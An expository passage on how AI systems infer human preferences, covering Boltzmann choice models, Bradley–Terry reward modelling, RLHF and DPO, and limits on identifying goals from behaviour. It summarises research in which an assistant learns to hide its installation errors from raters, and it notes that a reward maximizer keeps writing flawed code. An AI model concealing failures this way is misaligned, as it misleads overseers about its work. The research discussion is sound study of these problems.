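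According to prospect theory, a psychological account of choice, people mind a loss more than they welcome an equal gain. A designer could allow for this by giving losses extra weight before applying the Boltzmann formula. Suppose fast delivery is worth 3 to a traveller who values time and 1 to one who values money, and the fee costs each of them 2. With β = 1.39, a traveller who refuses to pay has a 0.8 probability of being the one who values money. If the fee feels like a loss and counts double, most travellers of both kinds will refuse, so that probability falls to 0.55.

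Habits are harder, because the choices depend on one another. Imagine someone who has walked to work by route A four days running, although route B is shorter. If an agent knows that the person wants the shortest walk, the Boltzmann model still predicts route B for the fifth day. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, applied the formula to whole policies instead of single walks:

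P(π) ∝ exp(β · J(π))

where J(π) is the total reward that policy π can expect. The agent starts with this as its prior and updates it as it watches. After four days on route A, policies that take route A become much more probable, and the agent predicts route A.

Laidlaw and Dragan tested both models on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. In all three kitchens tested, the Boltzmann model was no better than random guessing at predicting a player's next action. The policy model predicted almost as well as one trained on many other people's games, and it adapted to each player within a game of less than three minutes. Both models were given the players' objective. Laidlaw and Dragan left learning the objective to future work, but pointed out that a model that can't explain behaviour when the objective is known is unlikely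 to recover the objective from behaviour.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), which studies language models as the choosers, adds habit directly to the formula. It adds a bonus b to the exponent for repeating the last choice, and allows for occasional choices unrelated to value. The same additions would help with the traveller. At β = 1.39, five express orders in a row give odds of 1,024 to 1 that the traveller values time if each is a fresh decision, but only about 8 to 1 if repeating the last order carries a bonus of 3. Allowing for choices unrelated to value limits how far a single slip can mislead the assistant. If one order in ten is a coin toss and β is 5, a slip raises the assistant's probability for the wrong preference to 0.94 instead of 0.993.

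Another approach keeps the formula and varies β. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, let it depend on the situation. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, set it separately for each judgement that people make between two answers from a language model. They ask another language model for the probability D that a cognitive bias influenced the judgement, and set

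β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(t − D)))

where t is a threshold and k controls how sharply β falls once D passes it. With t = 0.5 and k = 10, a judgement with D = 0.1 counts about fifty times as much as one with D = 0.9. D depends on the answer as well as the question, so somebody who sees through a trick question still gets full weight.

Horter and colleagues trained models on questions designed to provoke biases such as the sunk-cost fallacy. In their simulated feedback, people preferred the biased answer three times out of four. The models they trained with a varying β chose the unbiased answer more often than models trained in the usual way. But the researchers used the questions' correct answers to choose t and k, and an agent inferring whether a traveller values time has no such answers to use. A low β also only makes the agent ignore a suspect choice, whereas the model of Evans and colleagues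 can learn from it. For example, that model can treat Beth's detour, a poor route to lunch, as good evidence that she is avoiding doughnuts.

### Options the person never considered

Columbia Public Health's *Discrete Choice Model and Analysis* explains that fitting a choice model involves assuming that the person considered every option in the set, but people often haven't. Suppose a traveller books a slow, scenic train although a fast one now runs at the same price. The assistant thinks the traveller is equally likely to want speed or scenery, and the train that suits their preference is worth 1 more to them than the other. At β = 1.39, the booking raises the probability that they want scenery to 0.8. But if there is an even chance that they hadn't heard of the fast train, the probability rises only to 0.6.

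The assistant then needs a model of what the traveller knows. Evans and colleagues built one by making the person's beliefs part of what the agent infers. In one scene, a walker takes the long way to the café and passes a noodle shop that is closed. The walker may have been avoiding the doughnuts, or may have wanted noodles and not known that the shop was closed. Observers who wrote their own explanations mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation, and the model ranked them the same way. In another scene, a walker ends up at the farther of two doughnut shops, and may similarly not have known that the nearer one was open.

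People can also be wrong about what they will enjoy. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) models a person who makes Boltzmann choices based on their current estimate of their own reward function. The estimate approaches the true function over time, and the total error after T choices grows more slowly than T. For example, a traveller might refuse night trains for a year, try one, and take them from then on. An ordinary Boltzmann likelihood gives the early refusals as much weight as the later bookings. An agent that allows for learning can give the refusals less weight, provided the designer has a reasonable idea of how fast the traveller learns.

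## The Bradley–Terry model and its assumptions about raters

Chat models usually learn what people like from raters who read a prompt and two answers, then pick the better answer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses many such choices to fit a reward model, a neural network that scores each answer. It then trains the chat model to write answers that score well. The likelihood that connects the choices to the scores is normally the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and is also used to rank sports teams by their match results.

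### From choices to scores

If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The first version is the Boltzmann formula with two options and β = 1. Fixing β doesn't restrict the model, because the network can scale its scores up or down instead. The second version applies the logistic function, usually written σ, to the gap r(A) − r(B). If 75% of raters prefer A, the odds are 3 to 1, so the gap is ln 3, or about 1.10.

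To fit the network, a program adjusts it to minimize

loss = −Σ ln σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

where the sum runs over all the comparisons, x is the prompt, y⁺ is the answer the rater chose and y⁻ is the other one. Suppose three raters out of four prefer A. At a gap of 0, the average loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.56 at a gap of 1.10, then rises to 0.80 at a gap of 3, which would make the fourth rater's choice very improbable.

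An answer typically appears in only one comparison, whereas a sports team plays many matches. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, contrasted this with a public leaderboard that ranked 130 chat models from more than 1.7 million comparisons. Because each answer is compared so rarely, a reward model has to predict scores from features that answers share. Sun and colleagues proved that, with enough comparisons and a suitable network, the differences between its scores approach the true differences, provided that raters choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula.

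The last stage trains the chat model itself. In the usual procedure, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) set out in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the model learns to maximize the average of

r(x, y) − τ · ln(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x, and π_ref is the same probability before this stage. The second term penalizes the model for moving away from the original model, because the reward model is accurate only for answers like those it was trained on. A larger τ strengthens the penalty.

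### Learning a backflip from short clips

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used this approach to train simulated robots and programs that play Atari games. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one, usually within five seconds. A clip's score was the sum of the predicted rewards for its steps. The program counted a tie as half a vote for each clip and dropped pairs that the contractor couldn't compare. With about an hour of feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, a task with no obvious reward function.

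They changed the formula in one respect. They assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, so the probability of preferring A becomes

0.9 · σ(r(A) − r(B)) + 0.05

Raters press the wrong button at about the same rate however obvious the answer is. Allowing for these slips in the model limits how much any one of them can distort the result.

### Doing without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, skips the reward model but keeps the Bradley–Terry formula. It relies on the fact that the best possible policy for the penalized objective has a simple form:

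π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / τ)

Solving this for r gives

r(x, y) = τ · ln(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + a term that is the same for every answer to x

The extra term cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared, so a program can put the first term into the Bradley–Terry loss and train the chat model directly on the comparisons. In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as the usual method at summarizing text and holding short dialogues.

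The same equation shows how either method handles disagreement among raters. Suppose the original model gives A and B equal probability, 75% of raters prefer A, and τ is 0.1. The reward gap is ln 3, so the best policy gives A 3¹⁰ (about 59,000) times the probability of B. The trained model will almost never write B, even though a quarter of the raters preferred it.

### What the formula takes for granted

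For the scores to mean what they appear to mean, five things have to be true of the raters:

1. They share one scale of value, so that one score per answer is enough.
2. Their errors are independent of each other and follow the same distribution for every answer.
3. Their preferences are transitive: if they prefer A to B and B to C, they prefer A to C.
4. Their odds of choosing A over B don't depend on which other answers exist or how similar the answers are.
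5. They see everything about the answers that matters to them.

The independent errors are the Gumbel noise of the Boltzmann model, which Sun and colleagues interpreted as each rater's personal bias. Averaging over many raters removes independent errors but leaves the errors they share. Suppose A is better by 0.5, but B is longer and every rater gives it an extra 1 for length. The fit then puts B ahead by 0.5, and hiring more raters only makes that figure more precise. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) applies this reasoning to raters in distress. If their working conditions push their judgements the same way, the bias can survive in the reward model even when the dataset is large. The argument is mathematical, and nobody has yet measured the quantities that determine the size of the effect.

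### When raters want different things

Suppose answer A is worth 1 more than answer B to each of 60% of raters, and B is worth 10 more than A to each of the other 40%. If one person's units can be compared with another's, B is better on average by 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 1 = 3.4. But each choice shows only which answer a rater prefers, not by how much, so the Bradley–Terry fit puts A ahead by ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41.

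*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. In the paper's hypothetical example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US government grant for students from poorer families. The chatbot learns to leave it out, which slightly helps most users and badly hurts those who need the money.

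They proved that, with unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, the fitted scores rank answers by Borda count, a measure from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that a rater prefers it to another answer in the set.

This gives raters a reason to lie. If there is a third answer, C, that everybody likes least, the Borda count of A is (0.6 + 1) / 2 = 0.8 and that of B is (0.4 + 1) / 2 = 0.7, so A leads. But if the 40% who want B pretend to like C better than A, A's count drops to (0.6 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.6, while B's stays at 0.7. A Bradley–Terry fit to these choices puts B ahead of A by 0.31, although 60% of raters still choose A over B.

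If hidden context shifts the value of each answer by independent noise with the same well-behaved distribution, the fitted scores still rank answers by their average utility. But Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can recover that ranking in every case from comparisons alone. A 60% vote for A could come from two factions, or from identical raters who each choose A 60% of the time. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), designers can't identify the types of rater from anonymous pairwise choices, and would need rankings of at least three answers.

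Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect on a public dataset in which raters had judged some pairs of answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The reward model's input doesn't include which standard a rater used. They gave the reward model pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a chat model produce something harmful, and counted how often it scored the harmful answer higher.

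| Comparisons used for training | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, with one score per answer | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, with a range of scores and a cautious rule | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last row shows their remedy. The model learns a probability distribution of scores for each answer, and the cautious rule uses a score near the bottom of that distribution as the answer's rating. A helpful but dangerous answer gets a wide distribution and therefore a low rating. This roughly halved the rate of harmful choices while slightly reducing helpfulness, and it did not require labels showing which standard each rater had used. They tested only the reward models and did not use them to train a chat model.

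### Cycles and near-copies

Three consistent raters are enough to make majority preferences intransitive. If the first ranks the answers A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B, then two out of three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The Bradley–Terry fit gives all three answers the same score. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a reward model can reproduce the majority preference on every pair if and only if those preferences are transitive, so replacing σ with a different curve would not help.

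One person can produce a cycle too, by judging one pair on accuracy, the next on style and the third on length. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a report on building a large preference dataset, describes human preferences as often intransitive. It searches for contradictory groups of comparisons and corrects them or gives them less weight. This makes the data fit the formula better, but it also removes evidence of real disagreement if that is what caused the cycle.

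Besides ruling out cycles, the formula requires odds to multiply. If A beats B by 3 to 1 and B beats C by 3 to 1, A must beat C by 9 to 1. Near-copies can violate this, as they did with the pony and the two bicycles. Suppose raters split evenly between a poem and a story with a spelling mistake, and 99% prefer a corrected version of the story to the original. The formula implies that 99% would also prefer the corrected story to the poem, but hardly anyone who preferred the poem would change their mind over a spelling correction.

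### Judging a clip by where it leads

Christiano and colleagues assumed that people judge a clip by the total reward within it. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives a counterexample with two clips of a car near a brick wall. In one, the car scrapes the wall but avoids a crash. In the other, it hasn't touched anything yet but is about to hit the wall at speed. The second clip has the higher total reward, but most people would prefer the first.

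They proposed that people judge a clip by its regret, which measures how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible. When actions have predictable results,

regret = V(start) − (reward in the clip + V(end))

where V is the most reward that the agent could still collect from a given position. Suppose each step costs 1 and the agent starts five steps from its goal. Two steps towards the goal have a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0, and two steps away have a regret of −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. Both clips contain a reward of −2, so the usual model predicts an even split. With the logistic function applied to regret, 98% of people should prefer the clip that moves towards the goal.

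Knox and colleagues compared the two models by teaching people a delivery game, in which a van had to reach its destination without hitting sheep, and collecting 1,812 preferences from 50 of them. The average loss was 0.62 for the usual model and 0.57 for the regret model, compared with 0.69 for guessing. This means the usual model typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of about 0.54, and the regret model about 0.57. The regret model predicted choices better, but neither model predicted individual choices well.

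The regret model also makes a demanding assumption, that people recognize good play when they see it. The difference between the two preference models matters less for ordinary chatbots, whose designers usually treat a whole answer as a single step. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes that the main method for fine-tuning language models can be derived from either one. The difference matters more for agents that work through a long task, if raters judge only part of the work.

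### Raters who see only part of the outcome

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies an assistant that installs software while a rater reads its log. The assistant can add a command that hides error messages. If a program is missing from the log, the rater can't tell whether the assistant never tried to install it or tried, failed and hid the error.

Suppose a failed installation is worth −5 if the log reports it and −6 if the assistant hides it, while not trying is worth 0. A rater who sees a silent log and thinks a hidden failure and no attempt are equally likely will value it at 0.5 × (−6) + 0.5 × 0 = −3. The honest log is worth −5, so by the Bradley–Terry formula the rater prefers the silent one 88% of the time. Training on these choices teaches the assistant to hide its errors. The rater would have to be more than five-sixths sure that a silent log means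 a hidden failure to choose the honest log more often than not.

Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, in which the assistant looks better to the raters by making them overestimate its work. The opposite fault is overjustification, in which the assistant accepts a worse result for the user to keep raters from underestimating its work. For example, it may fill the log with details that the user doesn't want, because a suspicious rater would take a short log as a sign that nothing happened. They proved that if the policy that looks best to the raters isn't optimal, and the optimal policy doesn't look best to them, the best-looking policy must show at least one of these faults compared with the optimal one. The proof assumes that what happened fully determines what the rater sees. The result also applies to DPO, which learns from the same choices.

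One problem is that the standard likelihood assumes the rater is fully informed. If the designer knows what raters believe when they see each log, the likelihood can include those beliefs. In four small simulations, this change led to the best policy three times, while the standard method never did. But a correct model of the raters isn't always enough. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant would have hidden an error, so the designer can't infer from the raters' choices how they would value each case. A reward function that strongly favours the hiding command can fit all their choices perfectly.

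### Whether the right order is enough

Sun and colleagues defend reward models by arguing that their probabilities needn't be accurate. A system that writes several answers and keeps the one with the highest score will make the same choice if someone squares or doubles all the positive scores, because it needs only the right order. They assume that raters are right at least half the time, and more often when the true gap between answers is larger, but they don't assume an exact relationship between the gap and accuracy. Under these assumptions, an ordinary classifier that predicts whether an answer was a winner can replace the Bradley–Terry model. The classifier worked well as an alternative in a study of more than 12,000 training runs.

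The defence works against objections to the shape of σ. It doesn't work in the Pell Grant or silent log cases, because the raters' choices there favour the worse answer, so the answers are ranked in the wrong order.

An agent that has to weigh risks also needs more than the order of preferences. The trip-booking assistant was 60% sure that the traveller valued time, and it took the mid-priced train because the train's score of 0.7 was higher than the flight's expected score of 0.6. If the mid-priced train had scored 0.5, each traveller's order of preference would have been the same, but the assistant would have booked the flight. The usual RLHF objective also depends on the size of the gaps between scores, because it trades reward against the penalty for drifting.

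### Replacing the score with a contest

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) replaces the single score with a preference model, which takes two answers and predicts how often people prefer the first. The method then looks for a policy whose answers people would prefer at least half the time over any other policy's. In game theory, this is a Nash equilibrium of a contest between two policies. The practical version also penalizes the policy for differing from the original model.

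For the three raters with circular preferences, the unpenalized solution is to give each answer a third of the time. In the example where 40% of raters lied about C, the solution is always to give A, which beats both B and C by 60 to 40, so the lie achieves nothing. However, this method ignores the strength of preferences, as the Bradley–Terry model does, so it would still leave out the Pell Grant.

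The method was first tried on summarizing text. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) later developed a more stable version and used it to train language models. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) uses a model with one part for an overall ranking and another for cyclic preferences.

### What laboratories used in 2026

According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the most common way to train reward models is still based on the Bradley–Terry model. Some reward models now write out their reasoning before they judge an answer, and *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling* (2025) shows how to train these with the Bradley–Terry likelihood too.

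The Chinese company DeepSeek moved further from the Bradley–Terry model. For tasks that a program can't check, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes replacing the usual scoring network with a language model that judges answers using rubrics, or written criteria. The model being trained acts as its own judge, and training improves both its answers and its judging. DeepSeek reported that this needs only a small set of human annotations. Relying less on comparisons reduces the need for a theory of how raters choose, but the goal then depends on what the rubrics contain and how the model interprets them.

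In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic listed "preference selection" among its crowd workers' tasks and described the aim of the later stages of training as behaviour that matches a written constitution. This doesn't show which formula the company used, because human choices can be used in a Bradley–Terry reward model, DPO or another method.

### Is the trained system a value learner?

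RLHF has counterparts to most of what Dewey's value learner needs. The candidate objectives are all the scoring functions that the network can represent, and the Bradley–Terry formula is the likelihood. But training normally keeps only the function that fits best. The chat model then learns to score well on that one function, much as the best-guess assistant booked a flight without allowing for the chance that it was wrong about the traveller.

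Christiano and colleagues described their method as an instance of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a human and a robot both receive the human's reward. In their version, the human can only state preferences. This is a fair description of the whole training process, in which the program fitted several reward models, asked people about the clips on which those models disagreed most, and kept updating the models as the robot learned. The robot's policy, however, only learned to maximize the predicted reward at each stage, and its objective never included the uncertainty about what people wanted.

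Suppose training did give a chat model the goal of scoring well by its final reward model. It would then be an observation-utility maximizer whose utility function was learned from data rather than written by a designer. If someone proved to it that the raters had overlooked security holes in the code they liked, it would have no reason to stop writing such code, because the reward model would still score that code highly. A value learner whose likelihood allowed for careless raters would treat the same proof as evidence about θ and change its behaviour.

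Training may not produce that goal either, because it makes high-scoring answers more likely, and many goals could lead to those answers. The clicker and the assistant in the trip example would earn the same score on every booking that raters judged correctly. A chat model might therefore come to care about what its users want, about their approval, or about neither, and the loss would be the same in those cases.

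Chat models infer what a user wants during a conversation and sometimes ask, but RLHF trains them to ask only to the extent that the reward model scores questions highly.

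## Why behaviour alone does not determine the objective

A designer has to supply Dewey's P2, the Boltzmann formula and the Bradley–Terry model. An agent might instead learn the link between behaviour and the objective from data, by watching a person long enough to work out both what they want and how well they pursue it. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proved that an agent can't determine both from behaviour alone, even if it already knows what the person would do in every situation.

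### One choice, three explanations

Their argument splits behaviour into two parts. A person has a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner covers everything about how the person pursues a goal, including their biases and their false beliefs. Together the two produce the policy:

π = p(R)

The agent observes only π, so any pair of p and R that produces π fits the data perfectly. Suppose a traveller always takes the train when a flight is also available. At least three pairs explain this:

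| How the traveller chooses | Reward for the train | Reward for the flight | Predicted choice | What the assistant should book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the option with the higher reward | 1 | 0 | Train | Train |
| Takes the option with the lower reward | −1 | 0 | Train | Flight |
| Takes the train whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | Train | Either |

Observing another thousand trips would not distinguish the three pairs, because all of them predict the train every time. The last planner ignores rewards, so it would fit equally well with any other numbers in its row. The same argument proves the general case, that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour when given that reward function.

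Scientists face a similar problem. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up essay, points out that no data can separate two physical theories that make identical predictions, but either theory will do for making predictions. An assistant also uses R to decide what to do, and pairs that predict the same behaviour can recommend different bookings. Armstrong and Mindermann used a theorem about corrupted rewards to show that, whatever policy the agent follows, some reward function that fits the data makes its loss at least half as large as the worst loss any policy could incur.

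### Why simplicity does not help

A traveller who always picks what they like least sounds contrived, so an agent that prefers simple explanations might be expected to reject that one. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They then argued in four steps:

1. No explanation can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. A program that produces p and R needs only one more instruction, "apply p to R", to produce π.

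2. Three degenerate explanations are barely more complex than π. One combines a planner that always outputs π with a reward of 0 for everything. Another gives a reward of 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to anything else, with a planner that takes the highest immediate reward. The third reverses the signs in that pair, so that the person seeks the lowest reward. Each needs a copy of π and a few lines of code.

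3. A reasonable explanation, meaning one that fits human judgements about rationality, needs more. It must also specify which of the person's actions are mistakes, and how serious they are.

4. If a reasonable explanation is available, so is its exact opposite, with both signs reversed, at almost no extra length.

An agent that favours short programs will tend to settle on a degenerate explanation of a person's behaviour. If it settles on the explanation that the person's objective rewards whatever they do, it will conclude that a traveller who overslept and missed the train wanted to miss it.

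The third step is an argument, not a proof. Armstrong and Mindermann supported it with an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable explanation of someone's behaviour would need to include the size of this effect and of hundreds of other biases. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and the same person may change their mind after hearing an argument. So even complete knowledge of someone's behaviour would not determine the size of many of these biases.

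The result also depends on the programming language. In a language where a single character stood for the right explanation, that explanation would be the simplest. But a designer would have to know the right explanation to invent such a language. Armstrong and Mindermann also considered measures that count a program's running time, and found that these don't exclude the degenerate explanations either. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be equally complex would exclude the three standard ones, but an explanation could still use one of them in half of all situations and another in the rest.

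In the language of Bayes' rule, the agent needs the likelihood

P(π | R) = Σ_p P(π | R, p) · P(p)

and this has no value until somebody supplies P(p), a prior over planners. The agent can learn a great deal about the link from data, but it has to start with some assumption about how people's choices relate to their wishes. Armstrong and Mindermann called these assumptions normative. They noted that people judge one another's wishes and mistakes all the time, and often agree, so people must share some assumptions of this kind.

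Paul Christiano made a related argument in 2015. He imagined an "easy" version of the problem, in which the machine has unlimited computing power and unlimited data about what a person would do. The machine could imitate the person perfectly. But to do better than the person, it would need a model of human error to determine which parts of the behaviour to leave out, and the data doesn't supply that model.

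### What stays ambiguous when the model is right

If the designer does supply the correct rationality model, the agent still has to work out a reward function from behaviour, which is the standard problem of inverse reinforcement learning. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formally introduced this problem in 2000. They already recognized that several reward functions can explain the same behaviour, as Skalse and Abate (2024) recount in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. For example, a reward of 0 for everything makes any behaviour optimal.

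This ambiguity is harmless when every reward function that fits the data would lead the agent to act in the same way. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) turns this into a general test of which changes to a reward function would leave the data the same, and whether any of those changes would alter the result the designer wants.

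For a person who follows the Boltzmann model, they proved that unlimited data hides only two kinds of change:

1. Potential shaping moves reward between steps so that the total still balances. If Φ(s) is any number attached to situation s, and γ is the factor by which the person discounts each step of delay, then

   R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

   leads to the same choices as R, where a is the action and s′ is the next situation.

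2. Redistribution changes the rewards for the possible results of an action while keeping their average the same.

Neither change affects how a reward function ranks policies, so an agent that knows the person's world and β can safely use any reward function that fits the person's behaviour. A perfectly rational person's behaviour would reveal less, because it shows only which policy is best, and two reward functions can share a best policy but rank all the others differently.

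Redistributing value among an action's possible outcomes, while keeping its average the same, can change which action is best if the odds of those outcomes change. Suppose trains run late half the time, and a flight is worth 3 to each of two travellers. The first values a punctual train at 2 and a late one at 0. The second values them at 5 and −3. A train is worth 1 on average to both, so they choose alike, and no record of their choices could distinguish them. If the railway then eliminates delays, the first traveller should still fly, while the second should take the train.

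An agent can reduce this kind of ambiguity by observing people in several environments. If it also had data from a punctual railway, it could tell these two travellers apart. It still couldn't rule out a traveller who always seeks the lowest reward, because minimising the negative of a reward function produces the same behaviour as maximising the original in every environment.

### When the model is slightly wrong

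No designer will have an exactly correct model of a person. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts a month early and still misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work, but an AI system that assumes people put too much weight on short-term rewards may infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing. It may then delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again. Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans warned in 2017 that a wrong assumption about human error can make the inferred objective arbitrarily bad.

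A designer therefore needs to know whether a nearly correct model gives a nearly correct objective. To study this, Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, used a distance based on how differently two reward functions rank policies. The distance is 0 if the rankings are the same and 1 if they are opposite. Almost all pairs of reward functions have a distance close to 0.5, so an inferred reward function at a distance of 0.5 from the true one is about as bad as one picked at random.

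One proof shows that if the agent has the wrong discount factor, however small the mistake, nothing guarantees an error below 0.5, provided that actions make some difference to what happens. The explanation given with the proof uses a choice between going straight to a destination and stopping on the way. In the version below, both travellers have a discount factor of 0.9, the direct route is worth 8 to each of them, and the second leg of the other route comes one step later.

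| | Reward for the first leg | Reward for the second leg | Value of the stopover route at 0.9 | Value at 0.91 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First traveller | 0 | 10 | 9 | 9.1 |
| Second traveller | 180 | −190 | 9 | 7.1 |

Both travellers value the stopover route at 9, so they behave identically. An assistant that assumes a factor of 0.91 will infer the same objective for both. But at 0.91, the first traveller's rewards favour the stopover and the second's favour the direct route, so the assistant must be wrong about at least one of them. The same problem arises if the assistant is slightly wrong about how actions lead to results, such as how often trains run late.

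Skalse and Abate also proved that small errors in the observed behaviour can reverse the inferred objective. Under the Boltzmann model, a traveller who takes the train 50.1% of the time prefers the train, and one who takes it 49.9% of the time prefers the flight. Confusing the two matters little if the traveller hardly cares which they take, but a traveller who cares a great deal and chooses very unreliably can also split their trips this evenly.

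With unlimited data, a wrong β does no harm by this measure, because it only rescales the inferred rewards and does not change the ranking of policies. The assistant that became too sure after one express delivery also had a wrong β, but it had very little data.

These are worst-case results. Few people have preferences like those of the second traveller in the table, who greatly looks forward to the first leg of the journey and dreads the rest. Skalse and Abate accept that excluding unlikely reward functions might avoid some of the problems, but the designer would then have to decide which functions are unlikely without excluding the true one.

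Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, also found that, in the worst case, a small error in the model of human behaviour can cause an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. But they proved that the reward error grows at most in proportion to the model error if the likelihood is strongly log-concave. Roughly, this means that one reward function fits best and the fit gets clearly worse in every direction away from it. They tested their theory in a grid world and a spacecraft-landing game, using simulated demonstrators and ten people.

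Skalse and Abate raised two objections to Hong and colleagues' theorem. First, many reward functions usually fit the data equally well, so no single one fits best. Second, Hong and colleagues measured error by the numerical distance between reward functions, which can be misleading. If one function gives the train 0.01 and the flight 0, and another gives them 0 and 0.01, the two are very close numerically but lead to opposite bookings. The theorem is therefore reassuring only if the designer can first narrow down the candidates and has some assurance that the remaining differences matter little for decisions.

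### Learning the errors and learning from them

Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's biases instead of assuming them. They simulated people with several biases, such as overconfidence and short-sighted planning, who moved around a small grid to collect rewards. They modelled the person's planning with a neural network that took a map and a reward function and predicted what the person would do.

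In one version, the researchers first trained the network on tasks in which they knew the person's reward function. They then kept the network fixed and looked for the rewards that best explained the person's behaviour in new tasks. In another, they knew none of the rewards, and they learned the planner and the rewards together while keeping the planner close to an optimal one. This second method assumes that people are reasonably good at getting what they want, which excludes the traveller who seeks the lowest reward.

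The results were mixed. Learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong bias, but the network only approximated planning, and the resulting errors outweighed the benefit. A better network might fix this, but someone would still have to supply the known rewards. They can do this fairly safely for a chess player who is trying to win. For most of what people do, though, writing down what they wanted in the training tasks would require the same judgement that the method was meant to replace. The method also assumes that people plan in the same way across similar tasks, which Shah and colleagues called a strong assumption.

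A person's errors can help the agent infer their objective if the agent has the right model of those errors. A perfectly rational traveller always takes the better of two options, whether it is better by 1 or by 3, but a Boltzmann traveller errs less often when the gap is larger, so how often they err shows how strongly they prefer the better option. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, proved that in some cases rational behaviour reveals nothing about which of many reward functions a person has, while Boltzmann behaviour identifies the reward function exactly.

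They also simulated drivers merging into traffic. Each driver had one of four reward functions, which differed in how much they rewarded speed, and planned three, five or seven steps ahead. The agent knew how far ahead each driver planned. The table gives the agent's average log loss, which is higher the less probability it ended up giving to the true reward function. An agent that had learned nothing would score about 1.386. The last column comes from a different method of inference and measures how closely the inferred rewards matched the true ones, with 1 for a perfect match.

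| Steps the driver plans ahead | Log loss | Match with the true rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.999 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.940 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.350 |

Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whichever of the four reward functions they had, so the agent learned almost nothing about their objectives from watching them. Drivers who planned fewer steps ahead left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. Watching a driver who planned three steps ahead gave the agent about as much information as narrowing the four reward functions down to two.

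In small random worlds, Chan and colleagues had the agent treat every simulated person as a Boltzmann chooser, whatever their actual bias. The agent's inferences could be worse than its prior, so it would have done better to ignore the behaviour. It often did much better when it assumed the right type of bias, even at the wrong strength. Assuming the wrong kind of short-sightedness could also give better results than the Boltzmann model.

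This is encouraging for designers who know roughly how people go wrong, and it doesn't contradict Skalse and Abate. In the random worlds, the agent had only 64 candidate reward functions, each made up of three rewards that could take four values. That leaves little room for large rewards that cancel out, like those of the traveller who loves the first leg and dreads the second. The people were also simulated. Chan and colleagues explained that nobody has a real person's true reward function to check the answer against.

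### Inferring one value from another

Behaviour also leaves some preferences unobserved. Most people have never found a scorpion in their bedroom, so an agent that learns only from their choices has no evidence of how they would feel about it. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, argues that the agent could infer the answer from other things people value, such as their health, as people easily do even for strangers.

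The proposal treats the value of an outcome o as the sum of its intrinsic value r(o) and the difference it makes to other outcomes:

V(o) = r(o) + Σ_x Impact(o, x)

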